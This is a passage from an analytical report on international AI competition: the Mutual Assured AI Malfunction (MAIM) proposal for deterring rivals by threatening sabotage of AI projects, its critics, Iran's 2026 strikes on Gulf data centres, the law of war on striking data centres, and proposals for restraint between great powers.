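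They might worry mainly about losing control of AI, though, and a country can fear that without planning to attack anyone. This fear could even make an agreement easier, since both governments would lose if AI escaped control. But it could also give China a reason to stop an American project it considered reckless, even if China trusted American intentions.

American statements may also persuade China that it is in danger. A US congressional commission recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies could use AI to gain military superiority and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Americans may hear a hope for lasting freedom in that phrase, but it may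 sound like a threat to the Chinese Communist Party, which has spent more than thirty years trying to avoid the Soviet party's fate.

An attack might also start with a dispute over something else. China claims Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If China was already considering using force over Taiwan, the chance to disrupt American access to chips could be an additional reason to act, even if China did not think stopping American AI was worth a war by itself.

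## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

If governments might attack a rival's AI project, fear of being attacked could also stop them from starting their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using this fear to keep the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states would deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

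### Why a great power would not wait

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is well behind. If the Americans lose control of the system, it may kill people in China as well as in America. If they keep control, they may be able to dictate terms to China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China's survival is at risk in both cases, so it would try to disable the project before finding out whether the Americans could control it. The same reasoning applies to the United States if China is ahead.

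The danger depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, not on how good either one is. A six-month lead matters little while both sides are progressing at the same modest pace. But AI systems might one day do AI research entirely by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about doing ten years of research in one year. At that speed, the first country to automate its research would make five years of ordinary progress in six months.

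Promises would not help much, because the commitment problem applies here too. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia. They add that a recursion would worry even America's allies, who would also suffer if the AI escaped control.

### From spying to open war

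Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to escalate in steps. They would begin with espionage to find out what the other side is building, then move to covert sabotage, which the victim might mistake for an accident, and then to open cyberattacks. If those failed, a state might physically attack data centres, and finally it might threaten things unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other government a chance to back down before the next.

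The paper presents this as both a plan and a description of the present. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and security at most AI companies is poor, so a capable state can already spy on these projects and disrupt them. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurs a forecast with a recommendation. A defender of the paper conceded in the comments that the paper could have been clearer. He said the forecast is that states have the means and the motive to cripple a rival's project, and the recommendation is to keep things that way as technology changes.

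Oscar Delaney later estimated the likelihood of the forecast in his review for IAPS. He thought there was about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened too, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39%, while subtracting ten lowers it to 15%.

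Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia can't hope to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Most of the debate is about the United States and China, so it may overlook the state that would lose least by attacking.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

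The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate even after the other strikes first. MAD deters both sides from using nuclear weapons but not from owning them.

MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, and a government that expects somebody to ruin its project has less reason to begin. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. Because MAIM relies mostly on denial, Hendrycks and Khoja reject several unfavourable comparisons with MAD. MAIM does not require weapons that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't even require the victim to know who attacked.

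In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says he thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace, he explains, depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. MAIM would instead make striking first the normal way of keeping order.

Hendrycks and Khoja more or less accept this description and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less encouraging than they intended, because years of sabotage and bombing have not clearly ended the programme, and Iran, unlike the leading AI powers, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

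### How to make the threat less dangerous

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want governments to sabotage each other whenever they feel nervous. They propose several ways to make the threat more predictable:

- Governments should tell each other which kinds of AI project they would regard as intolerable, and how their response would escalate.
- They should learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.
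- Companies should build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Governments should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They should eventually let each other verify what they are doing, for example by tracking the location of AI chips and using AI to help inspect data centres.

Only the last of these clearly needs an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could begin with spies and hackers and develop into an inspection system. They doubt governments will accept intrusive inspections unless something frightens them into it. They hope only to prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

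The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants an international halt to advanced AI. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds MAIM's plan for inspections circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has gone too far, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them. To get the first inspections, a state might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that espionage could provide enough information to get started, but it would have to work well.

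### Can rivals see the danger coming?

A breakthrough in an AI laboratory may be invisible from outside, unlike a missile launch, which early-warning systems can detect. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than comparable American systems, and senior American officials admitted they were surprised.

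Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only building a national cloud computing service. They might also overlook a new design until China had superintelligence. A spy who can measure a model's progress may also be able to steal the model, and the victim can't easily tell which the spy intends to do. Governments might also plant false evidence to make themselves look further behind than they are.

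A state can rationally attack on weak evidence if the loss it fears is large enough. Suppose its leaders are sure that sabotage would work, and think domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict sabotage would cause. They would do better to attack whenever the chance of a real bid for dominance was above 10%. If they attacked at that threshold and their estimates were accurate, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that posed no such threat.

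Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published RAND's first response to MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the proposal. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could escalate, since a government that expects to be attacked because it looks close to superintelligence may decide to attack first.

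Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, frightened governments would have just as little information and no agreed steps to slow them down. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the fear, but their reply supports inspections more than threats. A declared policy of sabotage could add to the fear, because a government that has promised to act will look weak if it hesitates.

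### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney say that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could use what strategists call salami slicing, moving towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line for sabotage at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do research without people. MIRI replies that waiting until then leaves almost no margin for error, and that automation increases gradually. A foreign spy would have trouble telling when the remaining human supervision had become a formality.

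*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on whether such red lines are a good idea. One former researcher at a leading AI company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Several researchers warned that the more precisely anyone defines a line, the less it corresponds to the real danger. For example, if the line were a score on a test, a laboratory could stay just below that score and become dangerous in another way.

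Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. So far, nobody has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still influence what people do. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and could use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had crossed one.

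Ambiguity can deter, but deterrence is harder with AI than in the power grid example because the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened at all. Everybody would notice if half of America lost electricity, even if they disagreed about how to respond. A small act of sabotage also does little to communicate a limit if the victim thinks it was an accident.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to detect and stop than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But such a rule would have a considerable drawback, because it would also delay useful AI.

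### What if sabotage only buys time?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore an earlier copy if somebody corrupts the model. MIRI also doubts that malicious software could damage most of a country's AI computers before their operators switched them off. Even Stuxnet broke only about a ninth of Iran's centrifuges. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but never managed to stop AI development.

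Rehman and colleagues add that giving up an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A government may therefore think it has little to lose by trying, especially if it expects an enormous reward.

A threat of sabotage can fail to deter a government even when the sabotage would probably work. Suppose being the only country with superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, an attempt costs 5, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage has a 90% chance of defeating the attempt, the government can still expect 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so it goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to deter it, and no known method is that reliable.

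The threat becomes stronger if it includes punishment. Suppose sabotage leads to wider hostilities, which are a further loss of 10 for the government. The attempt is now worth 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, and the government gives up. But MIRI points out that this makes MAIM much more dangerous, because the threat now depends on attacking things besides AI. Cautious leaders might give up even without the threat of punishment, since many people would turn down a gamble that usually ends in failure and conflict.

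Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Sabotage could slow the rival down, force it to spend money on protection, and steer it away from a recursion and towards safer methods. If the rival carried on anyway, other states would at least know its intentions and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably include war.

They are right that a delay can be valuable, particularly if governments use it to negotiate. But a regime in which both countries keep building AI while damaging each other's projects is far less attractive than the one the name MAIM suggests. It might also get worse over time, because each attack would show the victim a weakness to repair.

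### Hidden and hardened projects

Wildeford and Delaney expect a threatened government to protect its AI. It could put data centres underground, spread training across many sites, or hide what it was doing. Better algorithms might also reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortifying AI projects would be slow and expensive. The largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. The supply chain for AI chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to disrupt it for months or years. A country that diverted money and engineers into fortification would fall behind in AI development.

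This is convincing for the next few years, but less so for a rich country that starts early. Fortification could also leave MAIM possible but make it more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, without the milder steps that are supposed to give governments time to reconsider.

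MAIM therefore requires each country to leave its most valuable AI projects somewhat exposed. An American president would find that hard to defend in public, and thieves or terrorists might also exploit the weakness. Delaney concludes in the IAPS review that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can't see or hack a project may bomb it instead.

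### Could it end in nuclear war?

Most governments regard training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that China would carry out its threats of sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. American leaders, knowing this, might treat any such threat from China as a bluff.

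Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They say people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd, but governments later built their security on it. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence.

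That may be a fair moral argument, but it does little to reduce the risk of escalation. Americans who had just lost a data centre to a Chinese missile would be unlikely to agree that they had started the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the power grid also weakens their case. If the vague threat of a nuclear response stops China from hacking American infrastructure, it may also stop China from sabotaging American AI. The two cases might differ if Washington cared less about a data centre than about the grid.

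Escalating in steps reduces the danger somewhat, because neither side has to choose immediately between doing nothing and launching missiles. This works best when both governments understand what each step means. Otherwise, a hack meant as a warning may look like the start of a larger attack.

### Racing to the finish

Threatening to destroy a project before it is finished gives its builders a reason to finish it quickly. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. The builders would be most tempted to hurry and skip safety tests when the project was close to success, which is also about when the rival would be most frightened.

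Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They do not believe a government that expected a strong response would pursue dominance whatever the risk. This belief is the least well supported part of their reply, because they have also argued that the winner would gain total power over every rival, and a government that thought so might accept a very large risk to win.

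Whether MAIM works probably depends more on the speed of AI progress than on either side's resolve. If a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, took only days, a rival might notice too late to respond, but if it took many years, the rival could probably keep up. MAIM makes most sense between these extremes, when one country can build a dangerous lead but slowly enough for others to react.

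Even if MAIM worked, people could reasonably disagree about whether they wanted it. Wildeford and Delaney note that it would preserve the present balance of power, including the Chinese Communist Party's position. The United States could instead fortify its AI, keep its progress secret and promise massive retaliation against saboteurs. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear communication. The IAPS review suggests the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time researchers need to make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominates. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may accept a considerable risk of war to slow it down.

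### The Threat of Sabotage scenario

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), examines what a world like this would need to remain stable. It calls the scenario "Threat of Sabotage". Countries keep their AI at a fairly low level because they expect rivals to interfere with anything more advanced. Some sabotage may occur, but the threat alone could be enough to hold them back.

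The central condition, as Barnett and Scher describe it, is that a state must be able to detect a dangerous project and respond to it within the rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If spies needed three months to notice the project, leaders one month to decide, and saboteurs two months to act, stopping it would take six months. That would leave a six-month margin if the breakout took a year, but would be too slow if it took five months.

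States could improve this margin by allowing more monitoring, as countries did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let them fly over each other's territory. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres or chip factories, just as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. Deleting advanced models would help too, though a rival would struggle to confirm that no copies remained. An early ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines could make secret projects less likely.

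For the deterrent to work, AI companies would need to keep out terrorists and criminals while remaining vulnerable enough for major powers to monitor and sabotage them. Those powers would also need methods that still worked after their rivals had learned from earlier attacks. It is far from clear that anyone could maintain these conditions for long.

Barnett and Scher compare the scenario with three others. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races for control of AI. "Light-Touch" is close to the present, with private companies in charge. Their ratings of the risks are judgements, not measurements:

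| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful values or regimes becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the Threat of Sabotage scenario as less likely than a national race to end in loss of control, because it slows AI development, but just as likely to lead to war. The threat doesn't by itself make AI safe. Two countries that no longer feared each other could still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher therefore see the scenario mainly as a possible route to an agreed halt, since both require countries to monitor one another and to be able to stop dangerous projects. MIRI favours such a halt, which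 may influence its view of the alternatives.

### Has any government adopted it?

No government has publicly adopted MAIM, and none appears to have formally rejected it. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China seems to think in these terms so far. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

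If MAIM already describes the world, MIRI asks, why has nobody seen the United States or China threaten or sabotage the other's AI, apart from export controls? Covert sabotage could be happening without the public knowing, but deterrence works only if the other government knows about the threat. Iran did strike data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but during a war that was not about superintelligence. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect MAIM to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility", which is more defensible than claiming that it already is.

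American policy also suggests that the United States is unlikely to accept mutual vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting that the United States leads China in AI and will continue to do so. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap. It recommends threatening sanctions and other penalties against anyone who steals American models or attacks the data centres that run them. Such a policy would try to deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

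## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

In 2026, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf, mainly those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Supporters of MAIM expect frightened states to attack data centres to stop a rival's AI, but Iran gave other reasons and was already fighting a war over its nuclear programme. Its attacks were probably the first deliberate air strikes on commercial data centres, so they are the best evidence so far of how such buildings hold up in a war.

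### From March to November

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

It is unclear whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site. Amazon said debris from a nearby strike had damaged it (Desmarais 2026, *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*). Fars, a news agency linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), said Iran had targeted the building deliberately, a claim Amazon declined to comment on (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Both accounts could be true if Iran aimed at the building and narrowly missed, though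 Iran also had a reason to present accidental damage as deliberate. There is less doubt about the Emirates. RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit both sites there, because it was hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is large.

Iran then threatened American technology companies by name. The IRGC's list of "legitimate targets" included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. An IRGC list had 29 sites on it, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. A March notice covered 18 American companies, including Cisco, HP and Intel, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

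It is less clear whether Iran hit any company besides Amazon in those first weeks. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* mentioned a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but a detailed Reuters account in September listed only the three Amazon sites. CNN counted at least five data centres attacked by Iran or the United States. One was in Iran, and CNN described the American attack on it as a response to Iran's strikes. The others could include the Oracle site, but CNN's count does not confirm that it was hit.

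The fighting paused in the spring, and in June the two countries signed a memorandum that collapsed within days. In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American forces bombed Iran for ten nights in a row. On 21 July the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). CNBC could not verify this at the time, according to a copy of its report that SeekAndFind (2026) posted as *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* on an American forum. CNN later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage. (CNN also dated the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, which is probably a mistake, since Amazon had reported damage there in early March.)

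Iran has since used the threat of attacking data centres as a bargaining tool. On 11 October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). He repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on 30 November. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* reported that day that no attack had followed.

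### Services, data and repairs

Amazon said in early March that the strikes had damaged the structure of its buildings and cut their power, and that water used to put out fires had caused further damage. An attacker can shut down a data centre without hitting its computers. Cooling units and generators often stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline.

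Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. On 11 March several Amazon services in the Emirates and Bahrain were still unavailable or unreliable. It isn't known whether the US military lost anything.

Cloud companies prepare for disasters. Amazon, for example, divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres, and places the zones far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach them all. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of a disaster in a given year, and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But that calculation doesn't hold for attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit every zone.

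On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they had stored only in Bahrain. It had also lost data kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

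*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Customers with no copy elsewhere lost the most. Some may have had little choice, because certain governments require sensitive data to stay in the country. A bank following such a rule in Bahrain could have spread its data across every local Amazon zone and still lost it.

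Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The company said it was replacing the equipment and would give an update "in the coming months". The risk of another attack may explain part of the delay, since few companies would hurry to install expensive computers in a place Iran has already attacked twice.

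Cheap weapons did much of this damage, though their exact share is hard to determine. The permanent loss in the Emirates followed a drone attack, but the IRGC says it also used cruise missiles in Bahrain, and those cost far more. By most estimates a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $50,000 each, a thousand would cost $50 million, less than 0.2% of the $30 billion budget for the first phase of the Emirates' new AI campus. Air defences may shoot down most of the drones, but the defender has to pay for interceptors, which can cost more than the drones they destroy.

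### A campus redesigned for war

The Abu Dhabi campus was supposed to make the Emirates an AI power. The plan, announced during Trump's visit in 2025, was to build five gigawatts of data centres on about ten square miles. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, a one-gigawatt complex called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

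In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It showed a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later told Reuters that the location was correct. The complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

By September the Emirates were changing their AI data centre plan, according to six people cited in a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase would probably continue where it was, with extra protection, and the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign included interceptors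 and electronic jamming, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

G42 said work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". But companies seldom announce doubts about a partner's flagship project. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect the cost and schedule. The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

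Spreading out the campus may hurt its performance less than it would hurt a site that trains the largest models, where thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. The campus is supposed to provide fast service to nearly half the world's population, and answering users' requests is easier to divide among many buildings. Each building would still need its own power, cooling and guards, so the Emirates would lose some of the savings that made one huge site attractive.

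Investors may be harder to reassure than engineers. CNN reported that insurance for data centres was becoming much more expensive, and that some insurers did not want to cover certain risks. Philip Wray, who heads property insurance at MSIG USA, compared data centres to giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and said owners could do little to protect them from bombs. The war has made the Gulf states' AI plans more expensive but has not ended them, because these states are still rich and committed to AI, and their energy is cheap.

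### Why Iran chose data centres

Iran officially justified the strikes on military grounds. Fars said the March attacks were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's armed forces and intelligence. In July the IRGC said it had struck Bahrain again because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted a different reason, retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Both July explanations could be true, since the strikes on Darkhovin could explain the timing and Amazon's military contracts could explain the choice of target.

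Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have contracts under a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the attack on Iran. But no published evidence shows that any of this work ran in the data centres in the Emirates or Bahrain. RUSI thinks Iran is very unlikely to have known whether it did, and so could not have counted on the strikes to weaken American forces.

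Iran's attempt to apply economic pressure explains more of its behaviour. Iran also attacked its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil. The Gulf states had spent years presenting themselves as a safe place to invest, and strikes on data centres damage that reputation. They also hurt the American technology companies whose shares have driven much of the US stock market's growth.

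Rezaei was open about this in November. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, quoted him as saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." He warned that every American family would lose wealth. In October, Iran's state-run Press TV had similarly warned in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) that further American attacks would put billions in investments at risk.

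Iran probably chose its targets partly for their symbolism. Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". An attack on Amazon also makes people far from any airbase notice the war, because they can't pay for groceries.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also blames American policy. To get advanced American chips, G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei. The article calls this a loyalty test and notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's list. The requirement may explain why G42 was listed, though its owner's job as national security adviser might have been enough. It can't explain the whole campaign, since Iran also attacked hotels and oil facilities unconnected to chips,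 and the Gulf states had hosted American bases long before they bought American chips.

Neither Iran's public statements nor these analyses suggest that Iran was trying to stop AGI. The strikes were poorly suited to that aim, because Amazon's damaged sites ran ordinary services for banks and shops, and the most advanced American models come from laboratories in the United States. Iran's threats also have a different purpose from MAIM's, since Rezaei wants to stop the bombing of Iran rather than the development of AI.

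That is deterrence by punishment, and its record so far is poor. The attacks in March did not stop the United States from resuming its air strikes in July. The threat could become stronger as Americans invest more in the Gulf, but Rezaei exaggerated it when he predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei gave no evidence for this, that Gulf air defences can stop many attacks, and that the United States itself is expected to have around half of the world's data centre market by 2030.

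### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of war lets armies attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified that treaty, but most governments treat this definition as binding on everyone.

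An attacker may lawfully strike a data centre that an army runs for its own operations, but not one that serves only banks and delivery apps. Commercial clouds are harder to classify because the same building can serve both military and civilian customers. Military use can make such a building a lawful target, but an attacker will struggle to confirm that use. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work runs. They can also move the work to another country quickly, so even accurate intelligence may be out of date by the time of the strike.

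An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an army uses 2% of a data centre to schedule deliveries of spare parts and can switch to another site in minutes, while hospitals and banks depend on the other 98%. Destroying the building would gain the attacker almost nothing and could do civilians great harm, so it would be unlawful. It might be lawful if the army were using that 2% to choose targets for that night's air raids and had no backup.

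Iran's legal case for its March attacks is weak. Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to check what a target is before striking it, but Fars said the strikes were meant to find out what the targets were. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Desmarais that the Emirati site was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. The July claim about military intelligence was more specific, but a company's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make all of its buildings military objectives.

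The economic motive would not help Iran in court either. Most governments reject the idea that an army may destroy something just because it makes the enemy richer. The United States has long held that an army may also attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. That makes it harder for American officials to object in principle, but even the American view would hardly cover an attack meant to shrink families' savings.

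Armies that rent space in commercial clouds share some responsibility for the danger, because the law also requires defenders to keep military objectives away from civilians where feasible. The Pentagon could reduce the risk to a Bahraini bank by keeping its wartime work in separate buildings and saying so publicly. But that would give its enemies a list of targets, so it may prefer ambiguity. James Shires of Virtual Routes, a British think tank, thinks an agreement to ban attacks on data centres is unlikely if countries are already willing to attack critical infrastructure.

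### Would anyone strike data centres inside a nuclear power?

When Iran struck a few of Amazon's data centres, two stronger countries were already bombing it and had killed its supreme leader, so the strikes added little to the danger it faced. A government that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would be starting a war.

The damaged buildings were also outside the United States, in countries that have no nuclear weapons. The American response was conventional, and CNN's report suggests that it included a strike on one Iranian data centre. An attack on a data centre in Virginia would kill people on American soil, and no president could treat it as only a commercial loss. Iran's strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether China would risk such an attack, or how the United States would respond.

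Iran was also close enough to the Gulf states to reach them with drones. But distance and nuclear weapons do not always protect a country from attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to destroy or damage Russian bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Like Iran, Ukraine was already at war and fighting for its survival. Both cases suggest that states are much more likely to attack AI projects during a war that began for some other reason, such as Taiwan, than to start a war by attacking them.

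An enemy that wanted to hurt American AI without attacking the United States itself might begin with data centres abroad, where the risk of nuclear retaliation is probably lower. It could do expensive damage, as Iran did, but it would have trouble stopping a leading laboratory that way, because so much of the computing power is in the United States, and Amazon alone planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. American companies that build in the Gulf to avoid local opposition at home are moving some of their computers to places where an enemy can attack them at less risk to itself.

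## Proposals to reassure rivals: restraint, resilience and agreed limits

Concrete and interceptors can protect a data centre, but they don't make a rival government any less afraid of the AI inside it. Some proposals try to reduce that fear, or at least the temptation to act on it. A leading state could show that it would not use powerful AI to end other countries' independence, or it could make itself so hard to disable that attacking it would be pointless. It could also agree with its rivals not to build the most dangerous systems. (MAIM includes some calming measures too, such as talks about red lines, but it keeps the threat of sabotage.)

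### The case for restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". The promise would have to hold even if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage and could trample its rivals easily. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might believe it is and attack before the United States gains it.

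Patell and Guest argue that the aim of reassuring China is to protect Americans, because a war with another great power would be terrible even if America won. This is their reply to American politicians who might call reassurance a favour to China. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to improve its chances of winning a war.

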